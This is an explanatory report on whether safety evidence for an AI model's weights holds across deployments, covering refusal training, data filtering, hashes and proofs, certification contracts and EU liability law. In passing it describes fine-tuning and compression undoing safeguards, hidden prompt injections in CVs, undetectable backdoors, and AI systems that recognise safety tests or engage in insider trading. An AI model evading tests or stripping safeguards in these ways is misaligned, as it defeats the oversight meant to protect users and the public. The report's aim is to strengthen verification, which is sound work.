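A fixed model version matters most in aviation, because tests can support a claim about how a runway detector behaves only if the aircraft carries the version that engineers tested. The FDA needs a fixed version to start from, but it can use a change control plan to authorise later versions that meet the same limits. A bank also validates a particular version, but it doesn't need an authority's approval for the next one. Under HIPAA, a hospital could install a new version every night without affecting its compliance, provided that the same parties held patient information and protected it in the same way.

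None of the four sectors lets an organisation carry an approval over to a new use just because the weights are the same, though earlier evidence can still save work. If the triage company applies to sell its adviser for children, it need not repeat its tests on adults, but for the FDA to rely on those tests, the company has to show that the weights are the ones it tested.

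## Whether safe behaviour trained into the weights survives a change of deployment

Suppose the developer of the open-weight model trains it to refuse unlawful requests and reports that it refused 99% of them in testing. The software company, the recruitment agency and the hospital would all like to rely on that claim, but the developer didn't test the versions they use. Each gives the model a different system prompt, the agency also fine-tunes it on old job adverts, and the software company also compresses it to run on laptops.

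### Is safety a property of the model?

A model can refuse a harmful request only if something in the text it receives shows that the request is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that the text usually lacks this information. A phishing email might tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open a link, as emails from honest colleagues often do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, someone who wants to mislead voters can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

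Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to put most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email. A company that runs a model for customers can also review an account's whole history, which reveals more about the user's aims than a single request does. The developer cannot do this for a model that people run on their own computers.

The argument works well for phishing but not for child sexual abuse images, which are harmful whatever the user intends to do with them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this exception. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another, but withdrew it because a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think it is worthwhile for a model to refuse to generate any nudes, since this inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write emails would.

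The essay also predates today's AI agents. An agent that writes the phishing email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has most of the missing context. An attacker could still divide the work among several sessions that each look harmless.

Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar, replied that safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. For example, the developer of an open-weight image model cannot count on downloaders to install a filter against abuse images, so any safeguard it wants them to have must be in the weights. Homework is a harder case for model-level safeguards, because a request for an essay on the First World War doesn't show whether a teacher has forbidden such help. O'Keefe's point concerns where to put safeguards, and a model with a well-placed safeguard can still be unsafe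 for a particular use.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of assessment. Upstream assessment examines what a model can do in general, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon. Downstream assessment examines a system in its setting. A humanoid robot in a care home, for example, needs limits on its force because it touches frail people. In a factory, the most important safeguard for the same robot may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomous functions before they approach.

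The division works less well when a company uses one copy of a model to do a job and another copy to check the results. The checker is meant to be a downstream safeguard, but it has the same weights, so an input that misleads one copy may mislead both. Engineers call this a common mode failure. To detect it, the downstream assessor needs upstream evidence about the model's weaknesses. McDermid and colleagues want weaknesses found in upstream tests to be described in a form that downstream engineers can use.

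They also compare the language models they discuss with the standards of safety engineering. Safety engineers may require fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations, whereas attempts to get round the models' safeguards succeeded in tens of percent of tests. Such a rate might be tolerable in a tool that drafts emails for one office, but not in one that sets the dose on a syringe pump.

### Training a model to obey the law

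Developers could try to make a model's behaviour more dependable by training it to follow the law itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should refuse illegal orders and not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. An agent told to reduce a company's tax bill could look for deductions but could not invent expenses. The proposal builds on the law of agency. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this body of law assumes human agents must obey the law even while serving someone else.

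O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned about governments using AI agents. An official given an unlawful order may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An agent trained only to carry out its user's wishes would have neither reason to refuse. Suing afterwards is often a weak remedy, because legal immunities protect governments and their officials.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes several places where developers could build in the law. They could add statutes, judgments and compliance manuals to the text the model is first trained on. In later training, they could use examples labelled as lawful or unlawful and adjust the weights to favour lawful actions. The effects of both steps are stored in the weights. An operator could also write a system prompt that names the applicable law, install a filter that checks proposed actions,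 and connect a tool for looking up current statutes, but someone who downloads only the weights gets none of these.

A model may know the law and still break it. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025. Yet Kolt and colleagues cite research in which AI systems engaged in insider trading. They add that most legal tests measure how well a system performs legal tasks, and few measure whether it obeys the law while doing other work.

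Developers would also have to choose which laws to include and how strictly the model should follow them. O'Keefe and colleagues think it matters much more that an agent avoids murder than jaywalking, and that requiring obedience to every law could be too burdensome. They also expect that agents should sometimes be able to take actions that may be unlawful, partly because it is often hard to predict how a law will apply. Participants in the Institute for Law & AI's 2025 workshop in Cambridge discussed how an agent that always obeyed the law could make some rules much more restrictive in practice, because legislators may have written them expecting only occasional enforcement.

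When the law is unclear, the agent needs a way to decide what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that relying on its own reading might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but it would have to assume that no one bribes the judge or hides evidence, since either might change the verdict without making the action legal. Prediction also works poorly for rules that bind a government but rarely come before a court.

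One of the duties that O'Keefe and colleagues sketch would forbid people, with some exceptions, from knowingly possessing an agent that does not follow the law. They suggest that possessing an agent could mean possessing its weights, in which case the legality of keeping the weights would depend on how the model behaves. But the same model might obey the law under one system prompt and break it under another, so a court would first have to decide which prompt to use when judging it.

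Their proposal for government agents avoids this difficulty. An authority would test an agent before deployment and permit its use only if it reached a minimum score. If the authority tested the complete agent, with its prompt and tools, the result would apply to what officials actually use. It would not automatically apply if another department gave the same model different tools.

### Laws that depend on facts outside the model

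Even a model that knows the law perfectly may lack the facts needed to apply it. Suppose a designer asks an agent to build a website with photographs. Copyright law may allow the designer to use a photograph under a licence but forbid someone else to use it. The agent cannot learn from its weights which licences the designer holds. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving such agents tools for checking licences and the uses they permit.

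The agent also has to identify which country's law applies, which can depend on the location of the user, the servers, the developer or deployer, and the people affected. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving the agent location data and a legal database for each jurisdiction. If a German company and a Brazilian company download the same weights, they have to supply different information for the model to apply the right rules.

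Laws also change after training. If a legislature changes a rule in March, a model trained in January may keep refusing requests that are now lawful, or keep helping with requests that are now unlawful. An operator can correct this by connecting the model to an up-to-date legal database, but the downloaded weights stay the same until someone trains them again.

A user can supply missing facts in a prompt, but may lie. A hospital could use its staff accounts to confirm that a question about a lethal dose comes from a pharmacist. The weights alone offer no way to check, so a public chatbot running on them has to trust the user, refuse everyone or look for clues in the wording.

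Relying on clues can itself create a legal problem. In an example from the Lawfare report, a model learns that men commit more violent crimes than women, and so refuses a request from a man that it would grant to a woman. The developer trained the model to prevent crime, but its refusals may break discrimination law. An examiner could test for this with paired requests, as with the CV tool, but whether any difference is unlawful would depend on the service and the country.

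### Refusing and not knowing how

A chatbot may fail to explain a dangerous laboratory procedure because the model never learned it, because the model was trained to refuse, or because a filter blocks the answer. The user sees much the same result each time, but these safeguards differ in what happens when someone copies the weights.

| Safeguard | Does it travel with the file? | How it can fail |
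|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Yes | Someone teaches the model the material or supplies it in a prompt |
| Trained refusal | Yes, at first | Further training weakens it, or a prompt gets round it |
| External filter | No | The new operator doesn't install it |

Trained refusals are fragile because the model usually still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. Jain and others concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely removes them. In the same year, Qi and others found that fine-tuning could undo a model's safeguards even when the person doing it did not intend to. Developers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of further training could consistently undo the existing methods.

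The recruitment agency could therefore accidentally weaken the model's refusals when it fine-tunes the model on job adverts. It would use far too little computation to become the provider of a new model under the European Commission's usual criterion. But the developer measured the 99% refusal rate before fine-tuning, so the agency should measure it again afterwards.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learns dangerous material. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The stricter filter removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last phase of training and let harmless ones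 back in. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions that are harmless in themselves but indicate familiarity with the subject. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the multiple-choice questions, so they removed any that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model could not compare the options, and in that format the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' general abilities did not noticeably decline.

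When trained on the missing material, the filtered models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models with earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not give them this knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material.

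However, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the dangerous information they needed, so a search tool could supply the knowledge their weights lacked. Circuit breaking helped against this and so complements filtering, but no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passages may gain little from the model anyway.

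A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness. It could train a model without the dangerous material, then connect it to a specialist database only for researchers it trusts. This would give those researchers a knowledgeable assistant, and the public would use the same weights without the database.

The experiment is good evidence that a gap in a model's knowledge can survive a change of deployment, but it tested fairly small models and measured danger only indirectly. Filtering is also easier when the unwanted knowledge is in recognisable documents. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses, but removing everything that helps a model write a persuasive email would make it bad at writing emails in general. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds for phishing.

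The software company's compressed version also needs its own test. In the earlier study of unlearning, compressing models by rounding their weights restored much of the knowledge that developers had tried to remove. The study did not test refusals, so compression may or may not weaken them too. Rounding should be less of a threat to filtering, because it cannot restore facts the model never learned.

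### New situations, same weights

Even if nobody alters the weights, a new deployment can present the model with situations its training did not cover, which researchers call distributional shift. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves from France to Germany. An assessor has to ask whether the road signs differ and whether signs that look the same mean the same thing. The size of the signs also matters, because it affects how far away the vehicle can detect them.

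The same problem limits what a hospital can infer from a developer's test results. If the developer trained the model on cases much like those in the test, a high score is weak evidence of how the model will behave in an emergency department. The hospital therefore also needs to know about the training, which the weights file doesn't record.

A test can also differ from real use in ways that the model detects. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which AI systems recognised that they were undergoing safety tests. Such a system might refuse an unlawful request in a test but carry it out in real use. Kolt and colleagues therefore want researchers to study deployed systems as well as run experiments. They also suggest repeating tests of agents at different temperatures and with different tools, since either can change an agent's behaviour even when its weights stay the same.

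### What the surrounding system changes

Parts of a system other than the model can make its behaviour safer. Kolt and colleagues give the example of Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that screens a model's output for types of harm based on legal categories, such as violent crime and defamation. A chatbot with this filter can withhold an answer that the model alone would have given.

The surrounding system can also make a model's behaviour worse. The developers of AlienChat blamed the language model for the app's obscene output, but Sun and colleagues report that the court found the developers at fault because parts of their system had elicited that output. An examiner could test that explanation by running the model with its original prompt and settings, then with the developers' changes. If only the changed version produced obscene material, the changes would explain the output, but the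 result would also show that a new prompt and new settings were enough to overcome the model's refusals. The developers could be at fault even if the model's supplier had exaggerated how reliably it refuses.

In early January 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. X first let only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's account on the network, which did not change what the model could produce. In mid-January, X announced that it would stop the account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

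A company can enforce a rule like that by checking the request, the uploaded photograph or the finished image, without retraining the model. The rule then protects people only from users of that service.

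## Tying evidence to a particular weights file

Suppose a testing laboratory reports that the open-weight model refused 99% of unlawful requests, and the hospital wants to rely on that report for the copy on its server. The hospital first has to establish that its copy is identical to the file the laboratory tested. A matching file name isn't enough, because anyone can give the same name to a different file.

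### Hashes, signatures and records of origin

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the laboratory prints the hash in its report, the hospital can compute the hash of its own copy and compare. A match shows that the files are identical, but not who made them.

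A signature adds the maker's identity. The signer hashes the file and signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key (*Sentry*, 2025). A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved this exact file. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), but operators have to set up their own signature check for when a server downloads a model.

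A signed record of origin describes how someone produced the file. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the usual contents for software: the builder, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components used. For a model, the record could name the training code and the dataset. The signature proves that the signer made these statements and that nobody has altered them since. Whether they are true depends on the signer's honesty, or on how well the system that generated the record resists tampering.

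### Honest copies with different hashes

The hospital may be running a compressed version that a third party made from the developer's weights. This file has a different hash, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The third party can sign the new file, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone who had planted a backdoor could also produce a valid signature for their file. A better check is to repeat the compression on the developer's file and compare hashes.

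That hash check can fail for innocent reasons. Liu and Tsai compressed the same model with the same instructions on two types of computer, and the resulting files differed in three of the four formats they tried. On one type of computer, the program combined a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which changed the rounding. When they turned this off, the files matched in all four formats. The change made the hashes differ as completely as those of two unrelated models, but it had almost no effect on quality. The two versions scored 10.744 and 10.750 on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

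Liu and Tsai also examined 198 of the most downloaded compressed models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None came with a record of the software settings an outsider would need to repeat the compression reliably. For four of the models, they worked out the missing details and could then reproduce seven of eight files exactly. Publishers could therefore make many more compressed models reproducible by recording a few more settings.

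Accepting a near match instead of an exact one would be risky. A statistical test could detect scattered tampering that affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but it missed a small, targeted edit. Even an exact match doesn't help if the developer's original weights were malicious.

### The same hash in a different system

The laboratory may have tested the model with a system prompt that told it to refuse unlawful requests, while the hospital uses a prompt about triage. The hashes of the weights would still match, but the refusal rate may be quite different. The same is true if the hospital changes the temperature, removes a filter or attaches an adapter stored in a separate file.

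The laboratory can reduce this problem by recording the settings and a separate hash for each of the other parts, including the prompt. Paul and Nandy propose automatic checks that also cover prompts and adapters, and trigger new tests when these change. The evidence then applies to a particular system, of which the weights are one part.

### Testing inside secure hardware

Comparing hashes is harder when the developer keeps its weights secret. The developer may refuse to give them to a laboratory, and the laboratory may want to hide its questions so that the developer cannot train on them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose running the test in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. The hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software it has loaded.

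The developer and the laboratory first check this attestation. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, and the laboratory sends its encrypted questions and test code. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights and the test. Later, a customer can connect to an environment that loads the model only if its hash matches the published one, and that attaches an attestation to every answer.

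The customer learns the score and that the audited model produced the answer, without seeing the weights or the questions. But everyone has to trust the hardware maker, which was Amazon's cloud division in the prototype.

Running a small Llama model on the prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues think secure GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

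Limited memory also forced them to test a compressed model. Their method lets a provider deploy the full model based on that test, with an attestation that the compressed version was made from the full one. The attestation does not show that the two behave alike. On one test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full model 58.9%, although the runs also differed in how much text the model could take in.

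### Proving a score without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such proofs for test results, so that a customer could verify a private model's score without trusting a hardware maker.

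*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for language models. The developer first publishes a commitment, which hides the weights but prevents the developer from swapping them later. The auditor then chooses the questions. The developer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produce the stated score. The auditor knows the architecture and learns the score, but learns nothing else about the weights or the training data.

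For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. At that rate, producing the proofs for a test with 1,000 such texts would take about a day and a half.

The developer must commit to the weights before it sees the test questions. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) designed training data around a test they already knew. The resulting model scored over 99% on that test and under 30% on new data of the same kind, but the proof of the first score would still be valid. Six of the nine published methods they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks.

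### Proving which model answered

A proven score is of little use to customers if the provider then runs a different model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that its responses came from that model. Generating a proof takes about 71 to 93 times as long as the model normally takes to process the same text, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026).

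In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the computation for 4,096 tokens on a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable covers every token of a reply, whereas FlashProve checks only one by default. But Sable does not hide the weights, so it suits open-weight models.

Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary calculations can round differently from one run to the next. In Sable, this version and the original model had the same first choice of next token 86.3% of the time. A laboratory's result for the original therefore doesn't automatically apply to the whole-number version, so the provider should have that version tested too.

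Song proposes proofs about the model as the provider runs it. The provider would commit to its number format and hidden system prompt as well as its weights, so a customer could detect a change to the prompt, which a hash of the weights would not reveal. To save time, the proof covers only a random sample of the computation. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work on each response and still pass.

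### Proofs of training

A proof of training would show that a stated procedure, applied to a particular dataset, produced these weights. It could support a claim about the weights' origin. An examiner cannot settle such a claim from the weights alone, as Thudi and colleagues showed for unlearning. Complete cryptographic proofs are still far too slow for large models. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes per training step for an old image classifier.

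*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method with less overhead. During training, a program records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, along with a hash of the data used. It links the entries so that nobody can alter one unnoticed. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded data produce the recorded change. For a model with two billion weights, this added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

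If the developer gives a verifier access to the training data, the verifier can check whether a particular text was used. The Apertus team could show in this way that it had skipped a website whose owner had opted out. With a suitable record of its training, a developer could also show that it had used differential privacy.

The practical version depends on a disguised program running on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot alter or imitate that program. The developer has to start recording before training the model, so the method cannot help with existing weights. The record covers particular texts, so it cannot rule out that the same fact came from another text, or show that the people concerned had consented.

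### What a proven test result leaves open

Proof that a test took place does not show that it was the right test. Even if the recruitment agency proved its model's COMPL-AI score beyond doubt, an authority would still have to decide whether that score is relevant to the CV tool.

No test can cover every input. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^50 possible ten-token prompts, so a billion tests would cover almost none of them. Testing can estimate how often a model fails on requests like those tested, but it can easily miss behaviour that only one unusual phrase triggers. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone who trains a model can plant behaviour in it that testing cannot detect.

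Hashes remain useful in that situation. If someone discovers a dangerous phrase years later, the hospital can tell from the hash whether its copy is the affected file.

### When a provider changes a hosted model

A customer who uses a model through an API usually has no hash to compare, only the model's answers and its name, which may refer to different weights over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* says that the company regularly updates the model behind the name "chat-latest" and recommends other models for products. In September 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would answer requests for its V4 Pro model with the smaller V4.1 Flash, according to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026). Customers could find out about the changes in both cases, and OpenAI also promises to email affected customers when it retires a model.

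Other changes happen without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months, requesting a single token and its probability every hour. The probability can shift if the provider changes the weights or the way it runs them. The study found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where a customer might expect the published file to stay the same. Two providers said they could not share details, and one of them added that it made changes regularly.

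It is harder for customers to check which model they are using if the provider returns only text. Even honest providers alter a model's answers through undocumented settings and default system prompts, as *API-TAIL* (2026) notes, so a difference in answers doesn't prove that the provider has substituted another model. A dishonest provider might recognise test questions and use the advertised model only for those, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025).

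A customer can choose a fixed version where the provider offers one, repeat its own tests regularly, and insist on a contract that requires the provider to announce changes. These steps make an unnoticed change less likely but can't rule it out. If the recruitment agency ran its CV tool on a hosted model, an unannounced update could amount to a substantial modification, and the agency might keep selling the tool without knowing that it needed a new assessment.

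## Certifying a component on stated conditions

A hash can show that the hospital runs the file the laboratory tested, but the 99% refusal rate also depended on the laboratory's prompt and settings. The laboratory could state those conditions in a certificate and leave each buyer to check whether they hold. This approach falls between certifying the weights unconditionally and certifying only complete systems. Aviation authorities reject it for most software, because evidence under DO-178C counts only towards the approval of an installation, but other industries already certify parts this way.

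### Assumptions and guarantees

Such a certificate has the form "if A, then G". A is a list of assumptions about the component's surroundings, and G is what its maker guarantees when they are all true. The maker of a crane hook might guarantee that it can carry two tonnes, assuming that the temperature stays above −20 °C and the load hangs straight down. The maker has to show that "if A, then G" is true, and whoever builds the crane has to show that A is true. At −30 °C the hook may still carry two tonnes, but the maker doesn't guarantee it.

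In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues call such a pair a contract and distinguish two kinds. Every buyer must meet the assumptions of a strong contract. A weak contract adds a guarantee for buyers who also meet further assumptions, such as a limit of three tonnes for cranes that lift slowly. One part can then serve different systems without its maker guaranteeing the same thing to all of them.

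### Four existing schemes

Under the FIPS 140-3 standard, an accredited laboratory tests a cryptographic module, the hardware or software that encrypts data, and an American and a Canadian agency jointly validate it. The NIST and Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) ties each certificate to a version of the module and the operating environment of the tests. Buyers must check that they have that version and decide whether the module suits their application and the threats it faces. Any change they make to the module voids the validation. At the lowest security level, buyers may move unmodified software to a compatible operating system and affirm that it still complies, but the agencies then make no statement about whether the software works correctly. Certificates also expire. Those under the previous edition, FIPS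 140-2, became historical on 21 September 2026, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, although the modules had not changed.

Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, an evaluation starts from a document called a security target. atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) explains that the security target fixes the configurations for which the evaluation is valid and the assumptions about the environment. The evaluation of a firewall might assume that it sits in a locked room and is run by trustworthy administrators. The evaluation covers the firewall's own functions, and the customer has to provide the room and the administrators.

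ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", such as a microcontroller, without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier assumes the safety requirements and the conditions of use, and lists both in a safety manual. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry's association, says the carmaker must then compare the assumed requirements with those of the actual car, check that every condition holds, and follow the manual or justify each departure from it. If something doesn't match, the carmaker must add safety measures or choose another part.

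One category in EU machinery law that bears on AI models is the safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which becomes mandatory in January 2027, defines it as a part with a protective function that its maker sells separately, and expressly includes software. A program that stops a saw when a camera sees a hand could qualify. Its maker can certify it separately from the saw because it has one stated function, but the saw's builder must still assess the whole machine.

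Partly completed machinery, by contrast, cannot perform a specific application by itself. A typical example is a robot arm without a gripper or a task. According to GIS Inspection's *Machinery Safety Standard and Regulation (EU)* (2025), the arm's maker issues a "declaration of incorporation" after showing that the arm meets the relevant requirements. The maker also supplies assembly instructions. Only the finished machine gets the CE marking. A general-purpose model resembles the arm more than the saw's safety program, since its developer has not given it a specific application.

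### A certificate for the open-weight model

A laboratory could issue the following certificate for the open-weight model that the software company, the recruitment agency and the hospital downloaded.

| | Memorised text | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | For 10,000 listed training passages about private individuals, the chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly is below 0.1% per attempt, with prompts of 50, 200 and 800 tokens and at every temperature tested | The model refuses at least 99% of unlawful requests of the kinds in a published test |
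| Assumptions | The file matches the stated hash, and nobody has attached an adapter | The same, and also: the developer's system prompt comes first; the temperature is 0.7 or lower; the language is English or German; all text comes from the operator or the user |
| Limits | Attacks known on 1 December 2026 | Single requests, not long conversations |

A guarantee about refusals can assume a particular temperature, but a guarantee about memorised text should cover all temperatures, because someone trying to extract personal data from a downloaded model can choose any temperature. In general, an assumption is useful only if the buyer can make sure it holds.

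To support the second guarantee, the laboratory could draw 299 requests at random from the kinds in the test. If the model refuses every one, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true refusal rate is at least 99%. The calculation is the same as for failed extraction attempts.

The recruitment agency cannot rely on either guarantee, because it fine-tuned the model on old job adverts and its file no longer matches the hash. Going back to the original file would restore the first guarantee but not the second, because applicants write the CVs and one of them could hide an instruction to the model in white text on a white page. Even with both guarantees, the agency would not know whether the model ranks women lower for warehouse jobs.

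Suppose the hospital runs the original file with the developer's system prompt, at temperature zero, and its nurses type their questions in German. Both guarantees hold. The first helps the hospital assess the risk to people in the training data, at least for the listed passages. The second is almost irrelevant to triage, because nurses seldom make unlawful requests. It also doesn't limit how often the model refuses lawful requests, so the model might refuse to discuss a lethal dose when a nurse has an overdose patient to assess. The hospital mainly needs to know how often the adviser ranks a dangerously ill patient too low.

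The developer could add a weak contract for triage, stating an error rate for adults whose symptoms a nurse has entered in a set format. It would then have to do much of the testing that the triage company does now. It might also have to seek authorisation itself, because it would be offering the model for a medical purpose.

### Can a developer list every condition?

A laboratory can check an encryption algorithm against known answers because each input has one correct output, but most requests to a language model have no single correct output. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes this difficulty for machine learning in cars and recommends different safety requirements depending on whether engineers can specify the function.

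Listing the conditions is hard even for ordinary parts. McDermid and colleagues describe a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might put one on each wheel, two at the back, or one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel. In their experience, analysing all the possible arrangements is more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

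Developers may also not know which conditions matter. Until researchers tried it, few would have thought to warn that rounding a model's weights can bring back knowledge it had "unlearned". A laboratory can avoid this problem by certifying only the exact configuration it tested, as the FIPS programme does. This makes the certificate more reliable but useful to fewer buyers, since anyone who needs a different prompt has to test again. The restriction affects the guarantee about memorised text less, because that guarantee depends on the file and hardly at all on what a buyer builds around it.

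### When certified parts work together

Suppose the software company puts a certified filter in front of the model. In separate tests, the filter let through 5% of unlawful requests and the model answered 1%. If the two fail independently, 0.05% of unlawful requests will get an answer. If the filter lets through every unlawful request the model would answer, 1% will get an answer, 20 times as many. McDermid and colleagues expect models trained on the same data to share limitations, so the company should test the filter and model together before relying on the lower figure.

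One part's guarantee can also break another part's assumption. A search tool might be certified to return web pages exactly as their owners wrote them. If the company connects it to the model, some of the text the model receives will come from neither the operator nor the user, so the model's guarantee about refusals lapses even though both parts work as certified.

ZVEI compares software that combines parts of different quality to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. This does not apply if engineers can show that the weaker parts do not interfere with the stronger ones. In a car, hardware can stop the radio's software from overwriting the memory used by the braking software. A language model has no equivalent barrier, because it processes its instructions, the user's question and any retrieved web page as one sequence of text.

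Existing schemes assess a combined product rather than relying only on the guarantees for its components. When a vendor adds an identity application to a validated smart card, the FIPS programme validates the card and the application again together. According to ISO (2022), Common Criteria has separate assurance packages for composed products.

### Shared testing and false reliance

The FIPS programme began in 1995 because separate evaluations were wasteful. Each government office had assessed encryption products without common requirements, so each needed its own expertise, and vendors had to support every evaluation. Buyers of language models are in a similar position. A thousand companies could test the same weights for memorised text and get the same result, while a small clinic may not be able to run the test. But the clinic can compare a hash and read a list of assumptions, which would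 also show the limits of the evidence, unlike the word "compliant".

But the clinic may see the certificate and ignore the list of conditions. Engineers make this mistake too. The chip maker Analog Devices has had to explain that a safety level comes from analysing a particular use and is not a fixed label on a component. ZVEI warns that carmakers can easily overlook the work of integrating a certified element, even though they employ specialists for it. Small buyers would gain the most from a certificate but are the least able to check its conditions.

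Automatic checks like those Paul and Nandy propose could confirm the hash, the system prompt and the temperature, but not that a nurse reads the advice before acting on it. A laboratory that wants to prevent false reliance should therefore prefer guarantees whose assumptions a program can check, even if that rules out some of the guarantees buyers most want.

### Liability for a defective component

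If a certified model contributes to an injury, the patient may want compensation from its developer as well as from the company that sold the triage adviser. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to older ones. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new law will cover apps, software and AI systems. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's parliament did not yet have a government bill on 4 December.

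The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but does not mention models or weights. It excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, but a developer would seem to have only a weak argument that weights, being a file of numbers, are information too. The directive covers software because running it can cause damage, and weights cause damage in the same way. It also defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product.

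If a defect in the model makes the triage adviser defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either company, and the companies can then settle how much each pays. The patient need not explain how the model works. The court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. It must also presume a defect if a company withholds relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. That evidence could include the test records behind a certificate.

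A certificate would give the developer limited protection. Neither a warning nor a contract can remove its liability to the patient. But a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the finished product. If the triage company ignored a stated assumption, for example by connecting the model to unchecked web pages, the certificate would help the developer prove this. It would help less if the developer could have foreseen that buyers would ignore the assumption, because courts consider foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective.

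A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market becomes liable as its manufacturer, unless the damage relates to a part the modification did not affect. That exception suits a car with new brakes and an old engine, but a company that has fine-tuned a model will find it hard to use because the training may have changed any of the weights.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. A woman whom the CV tool ranks too low therefore has no claim under the directive and must rely on other laws. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability and that its lawmakers disagree about reviving the idea.

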